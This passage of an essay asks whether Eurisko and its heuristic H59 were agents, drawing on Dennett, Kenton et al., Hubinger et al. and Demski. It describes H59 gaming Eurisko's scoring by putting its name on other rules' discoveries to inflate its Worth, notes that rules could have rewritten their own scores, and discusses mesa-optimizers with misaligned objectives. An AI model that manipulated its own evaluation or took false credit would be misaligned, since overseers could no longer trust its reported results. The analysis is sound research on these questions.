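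Drexler thought people could avoid this trade-off by setting objectives and monitoring results from outside the research loop, without approving every step. Lenat's morning reviews were an early version of this arrangement. He caught H59 through them, but only after its false score could have affected which rules ran.

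## Was Eurisko, or any of its heuristics, an agent?

The view that search is benign concerns aims as well as harm. Whether Eurisko had aims of its own depends on whether it was an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions for their effects and would choose differently if the effects were different. The three candidates are H59, the rule that put its name on other rules' conjectures; Eurisko as a whole; and Eurisko together with Lenat, who pruned its rules every morning. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for agency, and the three candidates get different results.

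### Did H59 want credit?

Lenat wrote that H59 "put its own name down", as one might write about a dishonest colleague. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of describing a system the intentional stance. It means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett was interested in systems for which this works "at least sometimes". In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counted any system that people can predict and explain this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

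Read loosely, this would make almost everything an agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a bottle cap acts as if its aim were to behave like a bottle cap. A stricter test is whether describing a system's aims predicts its behavior better than describing how it works. Computer users mostly rely on the second kind of description, which Dennett called the design stance. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains that they expect the machine to do what it was designed to do, without thinking about its circuits.

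Nobody designed H59, but its mechanism is simple. When a new conjecture has a high Worth, H59 adds its own name to the conjecture's discoverers. The hypothesis that H59 wants a high Worth predicts the same signatures, but also other behaviour. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and data, so a rule that wanted a high Worth could have written a large number into its own Worth slot or lowered its rivals' scores. Lenat reported no such behaviour, so the simple mechanism predicts what H59 did better than an aim does.

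Stating the aim doesn't shorten the description either. An earlier proposal counts a system as an agent if stating its objective makes its behaviour quicker to describe. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) see a problem with this proposal, because when behaviour is very simple, stating the objective can't make the description any shorter.

John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, argued in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that words such as "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories and break down when somebody demands a definition for every possible case. On this view, "H59 was after credit" is acceptable shorthand, and there may be no exact line between rules that want things and rules that don't. But we can still ask what H59 would have done in other circumstances.

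### Would H59 have acted differently?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse gets where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

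0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose somebody moves the cheese, so that the probability of finding it on the right is only 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change, perhaps over many trials, will go left. But a rock that happens to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, even if it is exactly the right size to stop the water now.

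H59 resembles the rock. If Lenat had changed the scoring so that each signature lowered H59's Worth, its code would have stayed the same, and it would have gone on signing as its Worth fell. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room.

They add that the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The same applies to H59, since Eurisko could adapt, but only by replacing the rule. If signatures had lowered H59's Worth, Eurisko would have used it less and perhaps deleted it, and some other rule would have ranked highest.

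### Did H59 search?

Hubinger and colleagues classify a system by its internal workings rather than by how it would behave. They call it an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, although a person optimized its shape. Sometimes one optimizer, such as the training process for a neural network, produces another, which they call a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"). The mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one that guided the training.

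H59 was not a mesa-optimizer by this definition, because it did not compare possible actions or estimate how a signature would affect its own Worth. It comes closer than one might expect, since it picked out conjectures with a high Worth. But other rules had already made those conjectures, and H59 only checked their scores.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objected that this definition leaves out too much. He distinguished two kinds of optimization. A selection process constructs many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best, so only the final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt, and everything it does along the way counts. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which must steer by what its sensors detect and cannot repeat the flight.

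A controller can be effective without any internal search. Demski ranked examples from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. Of these, only the chess program clearly searches, but he thought things become "agent-like" earlier in the ranking. H59 could therefore fail Hubinger and colleagues' test and still be a simple controller.

If H59 was an agent, it was a very simple one. It had something like a sensor, the check for a high Worth, and something like an actuator, the instruction to add a name. But a thermostat also responds to its results, because it switches the heater off once the room is warm. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59's own score affected what it did, so H59 seems less like an agent than a thermostat is, though more like one than a bottle cap is.

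### How a rule can take credit without wanting it

Selection is enough to explain why H59 behaved so much like a rule with an aim, even if it had none. Eurisko kept and used whichever variants it credited with good results in its records, however they had arisen.

H59's code had to contain a name, which it handled only as text to copy into a list. The list recorded which rules deserved credit only because a different part of Eurisko used it that way, so H59 never needed to represent credit.

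The timing also fits, since Lenat called H59 one of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesized. Suppose it was among the first ten. The chance of seeing such a rule so early would be about 1 percent if one new rule in a thousand took undeserved credit, and about 40 percent if one in twenty did. This is a rough argument from a single case, and Lenat may have ignored many failed variants when he counted. Still, it suggests that rules like H59 were easy to reach by small changes. A rule that could plan would have needed many more parts to work together, so it is much less likely to have appeared that early.

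A similar pattern occurs in genes. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines a selfish genetic element as a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or is harmed. The idea reached a wide scientific audience in 1980, about a year before H59 appeared, when *Nature* printed two papers on "selfish DNA". The word "selfish" describes only the effect, because DNA has no wishes. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) write in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* that biologists once considered these elements oddities but now find them across the tree of life.

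Ågren and Clark trace the problem to genes that have some control over their own transmission. Eurisko's rules had comparable control over the records that determined their use and survival. *When Homing Endonuclease Meets Transposon* (2026) says that some selfish elements copy themselves more often than the rest of the genome, while others distort how genes pass from parent to offspring. H59 was more like the second kind, because it distorted the process that chose among rules and, as far as anyone reported, made no copies of itself. The likeness is limited, because a gene has to reach the next generation and H59 only had to stay in the same program.

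A selfish genetic element does not always harm its host. *A toxin-antidote selfish element increases fitness of its host* (2023) describes one that is beneficial overall, although elements of this type typically spread by poisoning offspring that don't inherit them. Likewise, a Eurisko rule could have done useful work and also put its name on results it had nothing to do with, and its usefulness would have made the false credit harder to notice.

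Genomes also have defences. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, found that the more a selfish element affects the organism, the more likely other genes are to suppress it, and the faster the suppression spreads. Selection also tends to push selfish elements towards larger effects, which makes suppression more likely. H59 was likewise caught because its score was extreme, but by Lenat rather than by another rule. A rule that removed false signatures would have spread in Eurisko only if doing so earned it Worth, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it would have.

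### Was Eurisko as a whole an agent?

Eurisko does better on these tests than any single rule, especially in the wargame. If we assume that Eurisko is looking for fleets that win its simulated battles, we can predict that it will stop using energy guns once armour makes them useless, and that it will find a different fleet if the rules change. We could predict the same things in more detail from the program's mechanism, but doing so would take about as much computing as running the program.

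Outside the wargame, it is less useful to describe Eurisko as having aims. Someone who assumed that Eurisko was trying to find good heuristics would not have expected it to reward H59, or to produce a rule for deleting all machine-made rules. They could still say that Eurisko wanted good heuristics but had false beliefs about which ones were good.

Kenton and colleagues' method can help check that reply, because it separates what a system ultimately pursues from what it pursues only as a means. The method is to cut the link between the two and see which still affects the system's choices. H59 cut such a link by accident, since it had a high Worth without any discoveries to justify it. Eurisko kept H59 and had no other way of detecting that the rule was worthless. So if Eurisko had an aim in its work on heuristics, the aim was high Worth, and good discoveries were only a means to it.

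This counts as an aim under the causal test because different scoring would have led Eurisko to keep different rules. For example, a simulator in which energy guns could pierce armour would presumably have led it to keep the guns. The change of fleet between 1981 and 1982 looks like a real experiment of this sort, but it is weaker evidence about the program than it seems because Lenat entered the new game rules and kept pruning the results.

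A program can pass a test that its rules fail, because the result depends on which quantities the model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the level of detail can affect whether the method finds an agent at all. They discuss a learning system made up of an actor that follows advice and a critic that tries to predict the rewards of each action. If the model leaves out the actor's choices, the system appears not to be trying to influence its surroundings, although it plainly is. Eurisko could mislead an observer in much the same way. The program pursued Worth, although neither its rules nor the code that calculated Worth did so on their own.

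Eurisko was also an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it constructed fleets and rules and scored them by measures stored inside it. It was not a mesa-optimizer, because Lenat wrote its search himself. The nearest things to mesa-optimizers were heuristics in which Lenat had encoded very general search methods, including generate-and-test and hill climbing, which repeatedly takes whatever small step improves the result. A heuristic of this kind runs its own search, so it would have been a mesa-optimizer if Eurisko had invented it, but Lenat did not report any such invention. He wrote that few of these heuristics had ever produced anything useful and that their Worth was fairly low.

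In Demski's terms, the fleet search was almost pure selection. When a fleet lost in the simulator, Eurisko had used only computing time and could try another. Eurisko's changes to its own code were closer to control, because there was only one copy of the running program to damage. When it overwrote information that Lisp kept about atoms, the change affected everything it did afterwards. Demski noted that clever searches usually combine selection and control, since each choice of what to test next uses up time the program can't get back.

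One person who replied to Demski objected to his distinction, arguing that a system built on one principle can imitate a system built on the other, so knowing which kind a system is doesn't help much in predicting its behaviour. Demski himself wondered whether he had described two ways of analysing things rather than two kinds of thing. In a 2021 reference entry, also titled *Selection vs Control*, he still presented the distinction as an attempt at clarification.

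### What changes when Lenat is included?

Eurisko and Lenat together easily pass as an agent, but mainly because the intentional stance predicts Lenat well. Lenat with a pocket calculator would pass too. He entered the tournaments because he wanted to win, and before the 1981 final began, he worked out how his opponent would react to the prospect of endless restarts and told him about it.

When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a person and a robot with the same goal, it assigned all their decisions to a single agent, an error they think future work should fix. In the wargame, Lenat wanted victories and the simulator rewarded them, so the method might also merge him with Eurisko without showing what each contributed. The two are easier to tell apart where their aims diverged. Lenat wanted useful heuristics, but Eurisko kept whatever had a high Worth, as H59 showed.

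| Test | H59 | Eurisko as a whole | Eurisko with Lenat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | no; its mechanism predicts it better | partly; well for fleets, poorly for heuristics | yes, mainly because of Lenat |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | no | yes, with Worth or simulated victories as its aim | yes, but the method may merge two agents into one |
| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | no | an optimizer, but not a mesa-optimizer | yes; the program searched and Lenat planned |
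| Selection or control (Demski) | weak control, without feedback | mostly selection | control, with selection inside it |

Eurisko's aims were narrow, concerning simulated battles and numbers in its own records, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it pursued anything else. But they still count as aims by the causal test, so the claim that a program that only searches has no aims is too strong.

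### Does it matter that H59 had no aim?

H59's lack of intention did not reduce its effects, and in one respect made it harder to deal with. A person who cheats may stop when cheating no longer benefits them, but H59 could not respond to a penalty, so a penalty would have worked only if Eurisko then used the rule less. Deleting H59 would not have been enough, because the rating of another rule that happened to credit itself with other rules' results could have risen in the same way.

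Kenton and colleagues conclude from such cases that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, so someone who looks for it only in the finished product may miss it. Similarly, Demski argues that a system without any internal search might still push powerfully towards a bad outcome, though not by planning a betrayal.

A stronger search could also produce rules that do plan. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Plants carry out behaviour that natural selection fixed in advance, but selection also produced human brains, which can search for their own plans and pursue goals other than reproduction. They admit that the analogy doesn't hold up if examined closely. They also cite more direct evidence from machine learning experiments, in which neural networks learned optimization algorithms through training.

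In Eurisko, selection worked against planning because planning was slow. Lenat expected a rule to run for about a minute, while a simulated battle took 2 to 30 minutes. A rule that compared ten options by simulating a battle for each would take 20 minutes to 5 hours, so it would have to be 20 to 300 times as valuable as an ordinary rule to justify the time. This may be why the general search methods scored so badly. Lenat wrote that it was usually more efficient to give the program a specific heuristic for a new situation.

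That balance could differ elsewhere. When conditions change, specific rules become less useful, as many of Eurisko's design rules did in 1982, and rules that can work out a new answer become more useful. A search with much more computing power could also tolerate slower rules. Nobody can yet say with confidence when selection would favor such rules. Hubinger and colleagues describe the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood, and they are unsure whether internal search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Eurisko provides no example of selection producing a rule that plans.

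### What would have been evidence of an aim?

The best evidence of agency would have been a change of method. When Lenat put some code out of the rules' reach, H59's signatures may have stopped bringing it credit. A rule pursuing Worth would then have tried something else, such as overrating the conjectures it made itself.

The evidence would have had to come from the same rule with the same code, because selection would explain a new mutant with a different trick as well as it explains H59. Watching for more signatures would not have been enough. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example of a program trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in those mazes can't show which. To find out, somebody has to put it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. An observer of H59 would likewise have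 needed to change what signatures did, so that they no longer raised its Worth or even lowered it, while leaving some other way to get a high Worth. If H59 had then stopped signing and taken the other route, that would have been strong evidence that it had an aim.

Lenat reported no such behaviour. That is weak evidence by itself, because he gave the whole episode only a paragraph. He also monitored the rule closely and described only one trick, which is stronger evidence.
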